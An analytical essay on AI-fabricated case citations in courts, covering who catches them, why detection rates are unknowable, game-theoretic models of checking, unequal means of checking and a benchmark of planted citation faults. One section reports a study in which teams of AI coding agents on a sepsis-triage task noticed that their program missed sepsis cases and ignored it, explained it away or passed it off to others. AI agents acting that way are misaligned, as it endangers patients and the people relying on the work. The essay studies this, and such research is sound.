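Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing lawyers often point out invented cases, but judges sometimes discover them. One of the clearest examples of a judge doing so is *Al-Haroun*, which the High Court decided together with *Ayinde*.

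In 2025 Hamad Al-Haroun, who was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and another company, challenged an order that gave them more time to file evidence. Both sides agreed that the judge, Mrs Justice Dias, could decide the matter on paper. One of the court's judicial assistants checked 45 citations from Al-Haroun's side and found that 18 of the cases did not exist, including a decision supposedly by Dias. Many of the real cases did not contain the quotations or support the arguments attributed to them.

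The bank had a lot of money at stake, but the High Court of Justice does not mention any complaint from it about the citations. Its lawyers may not have checked papers about a short extension of time, or they may have checked and the judges saw no need to say so. Even a researcher who read every decision would find it hard to code who noticed first in cases like this.

Al-Haroun had produced the citations with AI and other online tools, and his solicitor used them without checking. A barrister who saw the papers advised against making the application but, according to the solicitor's lawyer, did not say that any of the citations were fake.

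A judge may also catch only some of the fakes in a document. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California case, a special master appointed by the court to handle part of the dispute questioned two citations in a brief. The lawyers corrected those two and refiled the brief with many other fake citations and quotations still in it. According to Charlotin, the two law firms had to pay $31,100.

While preparing for a hearing, judges on a New York appeals court found at least three citations to apparently fictitious cases and ten that misrepresented the law. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* says one judge asked the opposing lawyer why nobody had raised the errors earlier. In *Noland*, a California case, the court was also the first to notice fabricated citations, which the opposing side had missed.

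### Fakes that ended up in court orders

In some cases both the opponent and the trial judge missed the fabricated citations, which then became part of the judge's own decision. This can happen because busy American judges often ask a lawyer to draft an order for them to sign.

*Torres Campos v. Munoz* was a dispute between former partners over custody of a dog. Leslie Ann Munoz's lawyer refused shared custody in a letter that cited two fake cases. Her former partner's lawyer replied without questioning them and later drafted a proposed order that cited them as real. The judge adopted the order.

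Torres then appealed, arguing that the judge had relied on fake cases. In March 2026 the appeals court agreed that this was an error but refused to let him benefit from it, because his own lawyer had not objected and had put the cases in the draft order. The ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* presents the case as part of a trend of judges criticising lawyers who miss an opponent's fake citations. In terms of the four steps to exposure, the appeals court believed Torres's report, but it came too late to help him.

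The losing side also caught the fakes in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case. The husband's lawyer had drafted an order that relied on two non-existent cases, and the trial judge signed it. The wife pointed out the fake cases on appeal in 2025, and the appeals court threw out the order. In Ars Technica's *It's “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, John Browning, a retired Texas appeals judge, said he expected more cases like it.

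The next prominent example in Georgia was a criminal case, *Payne v. State*. Neither the prosecutor nor the trial judge caught the invented citations, which the state's Supreme Court addressed in May 2026.

A fabricated citation becomes more dangerous once a judge signs an order containing it, because someone checking whether the case exists may find it in that genuine order and take that as confirmation. These three fabrications came to light only because someone appealed. Most losing parties don't appeal, so an invented case in an ordinary trial court order may never get another reader with a reason to look it up.

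### Why there is no detection rate

A detection rate is the number of fabrications caught divided by the number that exist, and the trackers can count only those caught. Suppose courts have identified fabrications in 2,000 filings. The detection rate would be 80% if 2,500 filings contained fabrications and 10% if 20,000 did, but the trackers would list the same 2,000 filings in either case.

LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* counts one documented hallucination for every 41,000 cases in the United States since January 2023. The article notes that some fakes get past both the opponent and the court, and that its total includes filings by people who did not use AI. The figure therefore measures how rarely a case enters the record, and is a poor guide to how often AI invents citations or how often people catch them.

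Many fabricated citations that people catch never reach a tracker. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession explains that court staff, judges or opponents may sort out a problem before the hearing, and that judges may leave it out of their final reasons. Some Australian courts do not name the lawyers they refer to the regulator.

The counts also depend on which court records are published. *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (The Volokh Conspiracy, March 2025) reported a search of Westlaw, a commercial legal database. Eight of the 11 opinions came from federal trial courts and only one from a state trial court. State trial courts hear the overwhelming majority of American cases, but their opinions rarely reach Westlaw. The public can also read most federal filings online, whereas many Australian courts publish only selected decisions. The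 United States may lead the international counts partly because its records are more open.

Courts also vary in how much they write. The Delaware Court of Chancery addressed hallucinations in *Leiske v. Kidd* in a July 2026 letter ruling, which *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) discusses. A spoken warning in a courtroom may leave no written record for a tracker to find. Gaps in Charlotin's list are also hard to correct for because he has not openly documented the details of how he collects cases, as Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) points out.

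These gaps probably hide more catches by opponents than by judges. An opponent can write to the other side and get a correction without involving the court, and the 21-day grace period in Rule 11 encourages this. A judge who finds a fake is more likely to mention it in a decision. Suppose opponents catch 80 fakes and judges catch 20. If lawyers quietly withdraw 60 of the 80, and judges write about the other 40, the record will show 20 catches by each group, and opponents will seem to have made half of the catches instead of four-fifths.

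*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) examined 111 million references in scholarly work rather than relying on complaints. Some references have always failed to match a known source because of typing mistakes or gaps in the indexes, so the researchers counted only the increase in the failure rate since chatbots arrived as a sign of fabrication. For example, if 2% of references failed to match before and 2.5% do now, chatbots have probably invented about one in 200. The audit found that moderation catches only a fraction of the invented references.

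The same method could work for court filings if researchers took a random sample of briefs and looked up every citation. They would also need a baseline, because lawyers mistyped citations long before ChatGPT.

### Estimating what everybody missed

When two checkers examine the same filings separately, comparing their findings can show roughly how many fabricated citations both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If half the fish in the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake.

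Suppose an opponent finds 60 fabrications in a set of briefs and a court clerk finds 50, with 30 on both lists. The clerk found half of the opponent's 60. If the clerk also found half of all the fabrications, there must be 100 in total. The general formula is

N = (n₁ × n₂) ÷ m = (60 × 50) ÷ 30 = 100,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each checker found and m is the number on both lists.

| | Clerk found it | Clerk missed it | Total |
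|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent found it | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Opponent missed it | 20 | 20 (estimated) | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Between them the checkers found 80, so about 20 got past both.

The estimate assumes that the two checkers work independently and that the fabrications the opponent finds are no easier for the clerk to spot than the rest. In practice, a fabrication that is obvious to one checker is usually obvious to the other. Suppose both check only whether each case exists, and the briefs also contain 50 false quotations from real cases. Neither checker finds any of these, so the formula still gives 100. The true total is 150, so the checkers missed 70 fabrications rather than the estimated 20.

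The estimate is also too low if one checker copies from the other. Suppose the clerk sees the opponent's list before starting, and 45 of the clerk's 50 finds are on it. The formula then gives a total of about 67. The checkers found 65 between them, so they seem to have missed only two.

The estimate can also be too high if checkers divide up the work. A clerk who concentrates on citations that the opponent did not question might have only ten finds in common with the opponent, which would raise the formula's estimate to 300. But courts have more reason to worry about underestimates, because lawyers, clerks and judges tend to search the same databases and suspect the same crude fakes.

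Court records rarely contain the two separate lists that the method needs. In *Ayinde*, the council had identified all five fake cases before the judge looked at them. In *Al-Haroun*, the judicial assistant provided a list but the bank did not. In *Mata*, the judge ran his own search, but only after reading Avianca's list. A court could create suitable records by having a clerk check a batch of briefs before anyone sees the opponents' replies, though the clerk and the opponents might still miss the same fake citations.

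The overlap between two trackers' lists might show how many published decisions both missed, but not how many fakes judges failed to notice, because those fakes will not be in any of those decisions. The lists are also not independent, since Liu and colleagues merged Charlotin's data into their own collection, and Charlotin finds some cases through referrals.

### From invented cases to false quotations

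Courts may now be seeing a larger share of errors subtler than invented cases. In February 2026, the month it decided *Fletcher v. Experian*, the federal appeals court for Texas and two neighbouring states said that the problem now often takes the form of "false quotes" or false statements of the law (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). The lawyer in *Fletcher* had to pay $2,500. Vaquill reports that she named two legal research products among her sources, and that the court did not establish which source had produced the errors.

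In *Zzaman*, a 2025 British tax case, a man representing himself used AI to write arguments that cited real decisions, but those decisions did not support his points. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October 2026 an American federal court examined filings whose author admitted taking statements of the law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, a guide from the nonprofit Free Law Project, also lists arguments that "quietly hurt the client" among AI's legal mistakes.

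Subtle citation errors can survive an attempt to correct them. A lawyer in Maine filed a notice of errata after problems emerged in one of her court papers. The judge read the sources cited in both documents and found cases that did not support the lawyer's points, quotations she could not locate and wrong page numbers. Folsom describes the sanctions order that followed in May 2026 in *Bogus AI-Generated Case Citations*.

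These examples do not prove that the balance has shifted toward subtle faults. Such faults appeared from the start. For *Mata*, Charlotin lists seven instances of misrepresented case law alongside ten of fabricated case law. Judges may also have become better at spotting subtle faults. But a shift would make sense if newer AI tools search a legal database before they write, since a tool that starts from a real case can still misquote or misread it.

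Such a shift could also explain part of the fall in recorded cases during 2026. Suppose that 800 filings cite invented cases and 200 misrepresent real ones. If checkers catch 60% of the first kind and 10% of the second, they catch 500 filings. If the mix changes to 400 filings with invented cases and 600 with misrepresentations, the same checkers catch 300. The number on record falls by 40%, although just as many filings are faulty and more of them contain the kind of fault most likely to mislead a judge.

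Charlotin's list will also omit some misrepresentations that somebody catches. Human lawyers misread cases too, so a judge who corrects a misreading may have no reason to mention AI, and the list includes only decisions that mention it.

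## Whether anyone has a reason to look

Opposing lawyers have the tools they need to catch an invented case, but they can catch it only if they look. The earlier illustration of the four steps to exposure assumed that opponents look half the time. Game theory offers a way to work out the rate from what each side stands to gain or lose.

### A game between filer and checker

The inspection game models one person who may break a rule and another who may check. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes it with thieves and inspectors, but it fits court filings with little change.

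Suppose a lawyer has drafted a brief with AI. Skipping verification saves the lawyer $500 of work but costs $10,000 if the opponent finds a fabrication. The opponent can check the brief for $200, and finding a fabrication is worth $4,000 to them in fees, credibility or a better chance of winning. Assume for now that every unverified brief contains a fabrication and every check finds it.

| | Opponent checks | Opponent does not check |
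|---|---|---|
| Filer skips verification | Filer loses $9,500, opponent gains $3,800 | Filer gains $500, opponent gains nothing |
| Filer verifies | Filer gains nothing, opponent loses $200 | Neither gains anything |

If all filers verify, checking wastes $200, so opponents stop checking. Skipping verification then carries no risk, so filers start to skip, which makes checking worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is one in which filers sometimes skip, opponents sometimes check, and neither side could do better by changing how often it does so.

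Let s be the share of filings that go unverified and c the share that opponents check. On average, a filer who skips gains 500 − 10,000c. If this were positive every filer would skip, and if it were negative none would, so in equilibrium it is zero:

c = 500 ÷ 10,000 = 5%.

An opponent who checks gains 4,000s − 200 on average, which must also be zero:

s = 200 ÷ 4,000 = 5%.

Doubling the penalty to $20,000 halves the rate of checking to 2.5% but leaves the fabrication rate at 5%, because the penalty does not appear in the second equation. Filers become more careful at first, but opponents then have less to find and check less, until being careless is worth the risk again. Cutting the cost of checking to $20 lowers the fabrication rate to 20 ÷ 4,000, or 0.5%, and leaves the rate of checking at 5%.

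The second equation also omits the amount that filers save, so its result depends on neither the penalty nor the gain. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes this as a paradox that undermines deterrence policy.

In this equilibrium, checkers examine only one fabrication in 20. Making checking easier makes fabrications rarer, but 95% of those that remain still go undetected.

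The assumption that every unverified brief contains a fabrication matters less than it might seem. At GPT-4o's error rate, a brief with 20 citations had about a 22% chance of containing an invented case. With that figure in place of 100%, about 23% of filings go unverified and opponents check about 23%, but 5% still contain fabrications.

### Filers who do not calculate

In the model, filers know the risk and weigh it, but many real filers don't. In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), a California Court of Appeal case, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. Amir Mostafavi, the lawyer who filed it, said he had not known that AI could invent legal authority, and the judges believed him. He was trying to check his work but did not know how. According to Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, he had used ChatGPT to improve the brief and then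 run it through three other chatbots.

The lawyer in *Dec v. Mullin*, which the federal appeals court in Chicago decided in March 2026, denied using AI. She thought she had copied two non-existent cases and an imaginary quotation from an older brief, though she could not find that brief. The judges found her denial plausible.

Some lawyers know the risk and carry on anyway. The judge in *Flycatcher* wrote that Steven Feldman was "not dissuaded by court orders or the threat of sanctions", as Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* reports.

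Suppose filers never think about being caught, and 3% of filings contain a fabrication whatever anyone else does. If an opponent gains $4,000 by finding a fabrication, a check brings in $120 on average. That is less than the $200 a check costs, so no opponent checks and every fabrication gets through. If the rate is 8%, a check brings in $320 on average, so every opponent checks and every fabrication is found. Raising the penalty changes nothing in either case.

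Cheaper checking still works, because a $20 check is worth its cost whenever more than 0.5% of filings contain a fabrication. Opponents would therefore catch the fakes in the 3% case as well. Cheap checks deter filers who weigh the risks and expose careless ones, so the case for them is stronger than the case for heavier fines. Filers who don't know that AI invents cases also need to be told, and the *Noland* judges published their opinion partly as a warning.

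### How people play the game

Rauhut and Junker tested the model on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Half could steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect them. A thief gained five points and the victim lost ten. An inspection cost five points and earned ten if it caught a thief. The penalty for a caught thief was six points in some rounds and 25 in others.

In theory, the higher penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left thefts at 50%. Inspections fell less than predicted, and thefts also fell. Rauhut and Junker concluded that penalties deter people because people are less strategic than the theory assumes. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, adds that people learn only slowly in this situation.

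*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) reports a later experiment with 200 people that varied the inspectors' reward. Higher rewards reduced theft, as the model predicts. They also increased inspection, which the model does not predict. The experiments support paying checkers more, but not the claim that penalties are useless. Participants also played 30 rounds and saw after each one what the people matched with them had done, whereas a lawyer rarely learns how many briefs contain fakes that nobody caught.

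### An advantage for the neutral checker

An opponent loses money on each check once fabrications are rare, so, unlike a court, it cannot credibly promise to keep checking. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call an inspector who announces a strategy and sticks to it a "leader". In a model of repeated inspections for stolen nuclear material, von Stengel shows how such a commitment can get people to obey the rules as long as inspections remain.

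Suppose a court announces that its clerks will check a random 6% of filings. Skipping verification then costs a filer $600 on average and saves $500, so every filer who compares the two amounts will verify. If each check by the clerks also costs $200, the scheme costs an average of $12 per filing. The size of the penalty matters again, because doubling the fine would let the court check only 3% of filings with the same effect.

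This is a point in favor of inquisitorial checking, since a court can pay for checks that find nothing. But a careless filer would not notice the announcement, and the clerks would still miss 94% of careless fabrications.

### What courts pay for finding a fake

Courts control much of an opponent's reward for catching fabrications. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, the defendants repeatedly flagged invented authorities. The judge dismissed the claims against them and ordered the plaintiffs' lawyers to pay more than $94,000 of the defendants' legal fees, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. In *Heimkes*, an Alabama lawyer had to pay his opponents over $55,000 for the time they spent dealing with AI fabrications.

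Other awards are much smaller. *N.Y. Justice Says AI Train Has Arrived For Lawyers* (Mealey's, 2026) reports an award of $8,000 for responding to non-existent cases and quotations. In Puerto Rico, several firms asked for nearly $88,000 after their opponents filed at least 55 defective citations, and the judge allowed $24,492, according to *Some law firms reap fees for opponents' AI errors* (ABA Journal).

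Even a generous award can be hard to collect. A judge ordered a New York lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the firms that uncovered his AI use because he gave them the "runaround" when they asked for their money (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*).

Fee awards generally repay work that a fabrication caused, not earlier checks that found nothing. If 5% of filings contain a fabrication and each check costs $200, an opponent makes 20 checks on average to find one. Repaying only the successful check would return $200 of the $4,000 spent. For most lawyers, the chance of winning the case, as the defendants in *Couvrette* did, is probably the better reason to check.

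Sylvia Noland sued the owners of two Los Angeles properties over her work as a leasing agent, lost, and appealed. The appeal judges fined Mostafavi $10,000, payable to the court. They refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees because its lawyers had not alerted the court to the problem and apparently learned of it only from the court's own order. The lawyers had also failed to submit a sworn statement of the fees.

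If a court refuses fees to an opponent who missed the fakes, the next opponent has a stronger reason to check. Suppose 8% of filings contain careless fabrications and the court would find half of them by itself. If the opponent collected $4,000 no matter who found the fake, checking would add 8% × 50% × $4,000, or $160, which is less than the $200 it costs. If the opponent has to find the fake to collect, checking is worth 8% × $4,000, or $320.

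### Must a lawyer check the other side's cases?

Several judges have told lawyers that they ought to check their opponents' citations. In *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), a judge in Minnesota's Hennepin County District Court found non-existent cases when she looked up the main authorities after a hearing. The opposing lawyer, John Braun, admitted that he had not reviewed the cases cited against his client. The judge called this troubling and wrote that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense". She did not punish Braun, who had cited no fake cases himself, but said that both sides must do a basic check of each other's citations.

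The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* quotes that ruling and similar ones from federal judges in Texas and Mississippi. Its author, a law professor, at first saw no general need for lawyers to check their opponents' citations. Many citations support points that nobody disputes, and even with software that checks a whole brief, the client must pay for a lawyer to examine each flag, rule out typing mistakes and write up the result. He now advises lawyers to run the software on their opponents' filings because he has seen how many judges get annoyed when lawyers don't check.

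*Dec* shows why judges and opponents can disagree about what is worth checking. Danuta Dec was challenging the government's refusal to waive an immigration rule. The false citations in her brief mainly concerned the standard of review (how closely an appeals court re-examines an earlier decision). The two sides agreed on that standard, so the government had almost nothing to gain by checking the citations. The judges still wrote that the government's failure to catch the errors "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree" than the errors themselves.

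A false citation on an undisputed point may not harm the opponent, but it wastes the court's time and can mislead a later reader. The $4,000 in the model covers only the opponent's gain. When the public has more at stake than the opponent, the opponent will check too little even if it calculates perfectly.

Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be "somewhat of a slippery slope". Hoffee and Berman, in *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations*, argue that the federal rules on signed filings do not seem to allow such punishment unless the lawyer repeats the opponent's fake citations in a signed response. They still think it is prudent to check an opponent's citations.

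Fairness supports the objection, because the person who files a brief chooses the tool, knows whether AI wrote the citations and has promised that the legal arguments are sound. Requiring the opponent to check the citations makes a client who did nothing wrong pay for part of that work, which is hardest on clients with little money. It may also encourage filers to leave the checking to the other side.

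Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* (2025) argues the opposite. It calls detection a form of financial self-defence and treats *Noland* as evidence that competent lawyers must now look for fakes. But the court in *Noland* only refused a payment, and LawSites' *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) reads the decision more cautiously, as a hint that professional standards are changing.

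When a lawyer misses an opponent's fake citation, withholding fees or asking awkward questions in court seems better than a fine. These responses reward lawyers who check without treating every missed fake as an offence. But both depend on the judge finding the fake, so they don't help when everybody missed it.

### When silence pays

An opponent who finds a fabrication may still gain by keeping quiet. The simplest reason is that the fake does no harm and isn't worth the time to expose.

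Another reason is that a warning gives the other side a chance to improve its case. Suppose a defendant facing a $100,000 claim has a 90% chance of winning because the plaintiff's main argument rests on a fake case. If the plaintiff uses Rule 11's 21-day grace period to find a better argument supported by real cases, and the defendant's chance of winning falls to 85%, the warning has cost the defendant $5,000 on average.

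The defendant might do better to reveal the fake in a final brief, after the plaintiff's last chance to reply. That could raise the chance of winning to 95%, but the judge and everyone else would keep relying on the fake until then.

A lawyer who has used AI without much care may also not want to start an argument about whose citations are real.

Reporting duties only partly solve this problem. According to UIC Law Library, lawyers must report another lawyer's substantial misconduct if they know about it, but they have no duty to investigate every filing. Lawyers who don't check a filing therefore don't learn of misconduct they would have to report.

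Staying silent about fake cases is also risky for the opposing side. In the dog custody case, Torres lost the right to complain about fake cases because his lawyer had not objected to them. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, roughly half the cases in a brief did not exist or carried the wrong court's name. Judges told the government's lawyer that exposing them would have strengthened the government's own brief. An opponent is most tempted to keep quiet when they expect to win anyway and think the judge won't check the cases.

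### Why more checkers can mean less checking

In *Landberg v. City of New York*, an appeal over a fall on a loose brick, judges preparing for a hearing found fictitious cases. The lawyers for the two defendants, the landowner and the city, had not told the court about the fakes. The landowner's lawyer said he had not noticed that the principle of law was wrong. The city's lawyer said she had not focused on that part "because it was not our issue". The presiding judge told them that "we rely on the bar so much in what we do".

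Each defendant may hope that the other will check. Suppose 10% of filings contain careless fabrications, and exposing one is worth $4,000 to every defendant, whoever finds it. A sole defendant gains $400 on average from a $200 check, so that defendant always checks. With n defendants, a check makes a difference only if all the others fail to look. If each checks with probability c, a further check is worth exactly its cost when

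400 × (1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹ = 200.

| Number of defendants | Chance that each one checks | Chance that at least one checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 29% | 65% |
| 5 | 16% | 58% |
| 10 | 7% | 54% |

Adding potential checkers makes exposure less likely here, because each defendant becomes less likely to check and the extra checkers don't make up for it. If a defendant gained the $4,000 only by finding the fake personally, all of them would check and duplicate each other's work. The result also assumes that the defendants don't talk to each other. If they agreed that one of them would check and the rest would share the cost, they could catch every fake for $200.

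### Diffusion of responsibility among AI agents

People tend to do less about a problem when others could deal with it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for the same pattern in AI agents, language-model programs that can run code and use other tools, in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). The agents shared a goal and could earn no fees, so the financial calculation in the inspection game could not explain any neglect.

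In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test group had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost across all 100 patients to at least $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to decide how much safety to give up.

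In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coders, all using the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the percentage of sepsis cases that the team's programs caught was about 59 points lower than the lone agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about five for the remaining two.

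The researchers had another model read the transcripts and note whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases and tried to fix the problem. These steps are close to looking, finding and reporting. With Mythos Preview, teams took each step less often than the lone agent did. Some agents noticed the harm and ignored it, explained it away or said somebody else should deal with it.

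The next table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, averaged across the five models. The last column shows how much of the improvement comes from testing, noticing and fixing.

| Arrangement | Improvement over the ordinary team (percentage points) | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 74% |
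| Team with a designated safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. The document probably worked by making each agent more cautious, as it did not lead them to test more. Using both the safety lead and the document was the most reliable arrangement across models.

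Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close it either. Researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the improvements can be attributed to the arrangements. The shares in the last column are weaker evidence of why the arrangements worked, because the researchers did not assign the testing, noticing and fixing.

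Teams also did worse than lone agents at recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, but diffusion of responsibility explained much less of the difference. The three behaviours accounted for only 16% of it, which was not statistically significant. A safety lead without the document added only 1.5 points on average, while the two together added 8.5. On a third task, writing consulting proposals, Srinivasan and colleagues found that an independent ethics lead more than closed the gap between teams and lone agents for Claude Opus 4.1, the model where that gap was clearest.

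None of these agents was looking for invented citations, and all were versions of Claude. Still, shared responsibility failed among them, which should caution judges who respond to fake cases by asking all parties to be vigilant. In a case like *Landberg*, a court could instead require the defendants to name one lawyer to check every citation in the plaintiff's brief, with the cost split between the defendants.

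## Unequal means of checking

In the inspection game, any opponent could check a brief for $200. That price may be about right for a company whose lawyers already pay for a legal database. A tenant with no lawyer can't get the same check for $200, and may not know that a brief can cite cases that don't exist.

Differences like this between two sides are resource asymmetries, and different kinds call for different remedies. One side may have more money, which buys more of a lawyer's time. It may have more of the skill needed to understand a decision and notice that it doesn't support the sentence citing it. It may have better access to sources, as the Post Office did when subpostmasters couldn't see Horizon's error records. Even between equally rich and skilful opponents, whoever makes a claim has an advantage over whoever answers it, because a chatbot can invent a precedent in seconds and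 refuting it takes longer.

### When the parties pay for the checking

Demougin and Deffains compared the adversarial and inquisitorial procedures in criminal courts, taking money into account. They found that the adversarial procedure always costs society less for a given level of justice. But the parties' wealth limits how much they investigate, whereas the state controls all the spending under the inquisitorial procedure. Reliance on private wealth can lead to inefficient levels of justice, higher social costs and large inequalities, so the inquisitorial procedure may be better even though it costs more for the same level of justice.

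In a hypothetical set of 100 briefs, each filed against a different person, ten cite an invented case. An opponent's lawyer, who already knows the dispute, can check a brief for $200. A court official has to learn the dispute first, which raises the cost to $300. But 40 of the opponents can't afford $200. The other 60 spend $12,000 in total and catch about six of the ten fakes. The remaining fakes, about four, all hurt people who couldn't pay. With the same $12,000, the court could check only 40 briefs and would catch about four fakes, but it could choose the briefs at random or start with those filed against people who have no lawyer.

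The cheapest way to check all 100 briefs is for the state to pay the 40 missing fees, which would cost $8,000. Legal aid and public defenders apply this principle to people too poor to hire a lawyer, but it works only if the state pays for enough of their time. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites caseloads of up to 525 minor criminal cases per defender in Utah and 1,000 clients per defender in Louisiana, which leave a few hours for each client. Looking up every case in a prosecutor's brief could use up much of that time.

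### Who lacks the means

People without lawyers file most of the AI fabrications and other AI errors that courts record. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession found that self-represented litigants accounted for 68 of its 87 Australian cases (78%) and 351 of its 520 cases worldwide. In Macintosh Zheng's Canadian count, they submitted the fictitious citations in 87 of 111 decisions (78.4%). Cheong and colleagues cite an April 2026 tracker count with a lower share, 803 self-represented litigants in 1,345 incidents.

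These figures show who filed the material, but don't directly show who failed to catch it. They may also exaggerate the share of fakes that comes from people without lawyers, because an opponent with a lawyer is more likely to expose a fake. Suppose people without lawyers file 100 fakes against companies, whose lawyers expose 60, and lawyers file another 100 against people without lawyers, who expose 20. People without lawyers would then account for 75% of the fakes on record, although each group filed the same number. Fakes filed against people without lawyers are probably among the least likely to be discovered.

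*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports that, across about 2.8 million US federal civil filings, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before generative AI became widespread to 16.94% afterwards. The rise persisted after adjustments for earlier trends, though that doesn't prove that AI caused it. Complaints whose style suggested AI drafting were more likely to be dismissed. Chatbots may make it easier to start a case without making it easier to win or to check the other side's replies.

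Lawyers also differ in their means of checking. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases in which lawyers had filed suspected AI errors. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 90% were solo practices or firms with 25 or fewer lawyers. Small practices dominate the American legal profession, as Pfefferkorn notes, so a high share was likely anyway. But a lawyer working alone also has no colleague to review a draft before it reaches the opponent.

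Some court rules assume skills that a self-represented litigant may not have. Ontario requires parties to certify that every case they cite is authentic. Macintosh Zheng points out that people who don't know that AI invents cases will sign the certification in good faith.

Someone who knows to look up each case may still be unable to judge whether it can be relied on. In *JNE24*, an Australian immigration case, Judge Gerrard told a lawyer that confirming the cases were real would not have been enough. The lawyer also had to make sure that they supported the principle he was relying on, that no higher court had since overturned them, and that they were relevant to his client's facts. Most people can learn to search for a case name in an afternoon, but these other checks draw on years of training.

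### Cases with no active opponent

A defendant who never responds to a lawsuit can lose by default, and a judge may grant an urgent order before the other side has heard about it. Only the judge and court staff are then likely to catch a citation to an invented case. If opponents check half of contested briefs and courts independently check 10% of all briefs, somebody checks 55% of the contested briefs but only 10% of the uncontested ones. Trackers of AI fabrications probably also miss uncontested cases most often, because few people read the filings.

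Even an opponent who takes part may not check the other side's material. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v GR*, a criminal case in the Supreme Court of Victoria, the defence submitted invented citations and quotations. According to the UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, neither side checked them before they reached the court, and the revised submissions also contained AI errors.

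Courts can't do all the checking that a missing opponent would have done. American state courts handle an estimated 66 million cases a year. Spending one minute on each would take 1.1 million hours, or the full-time work of about 600 people. Many of those cases are traffic offences with no legal argument to check, but checking the rest would still overwhelm most courts' staff.

A court that can check only a few briefs should begin with the uncontested ones, since no opponent can check them. If opponents check half of the contested briefs, half of the court's checks on contested briefs will duplicate theirs.

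### Cheap to write, expensive to refute

A chatbot can write a legal brief with 20 citations in less time than a lawyer takes to look up the first one. At three minutes each, looking up all 20 takes an hour and costs $200 if the lawyer charges $200 an hour. Reading enough of each decision to see whether it supports the argument takes much longer. At 20 minutes per decision, it takes nearly seven hours and costs about $1,330.

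In the inspection game, raising the cost of a check from $200 to $1,330 raises the share of fabricated filings from 5% to 33%. This suggests that misrepresentation could be more common than invention because it costs more to check, even if courts punished both equally.

The volume of filings adds to the burden of checking. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession lists "flooding" as a recurring problem, in which long and often incoherent or irrelevant AI-written documents burden courts and opponents. Liu and colleagues expect cheaper drafting to increase the number of filings, so the work of checking could grow even as models become more accurate. If the error rate halved while the number of citations tripled, courts would receive 50% more invented cases.

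A company and a self-represented litigant with a chatbot can impose these costs on each other, but the company can usually pay someone to answer.

### How well software finds the faults

Software could narrow the gap by making a claim almost as easy to check as to invent. To test how well this works, Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short passages with known faults. A thousand come from federal appeal briefs, and the researchers planted faults in half of them. The other 300 are AI-written statements of what real cases decided, from a dataset by Matthew Dahl and colleagues. Liu's team compared all 300 with the decisions and found that only 42 were free of hallucination.

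The researchers planted non-existent citations by combining the name of an imaginary law report series with random volume and page numbers. They created mismatched names by attaching the name of one real case to the citation of another. They changed page references to point to an earlier page of the same decision. An AI model replaced a word or two in quotations with synonyms, and altered statements of what a case had decided to make them false. Changes to a citation or case name applied throughout the brief, so a checker couldn't spot the fault by finding the correct version elsewhere in it.

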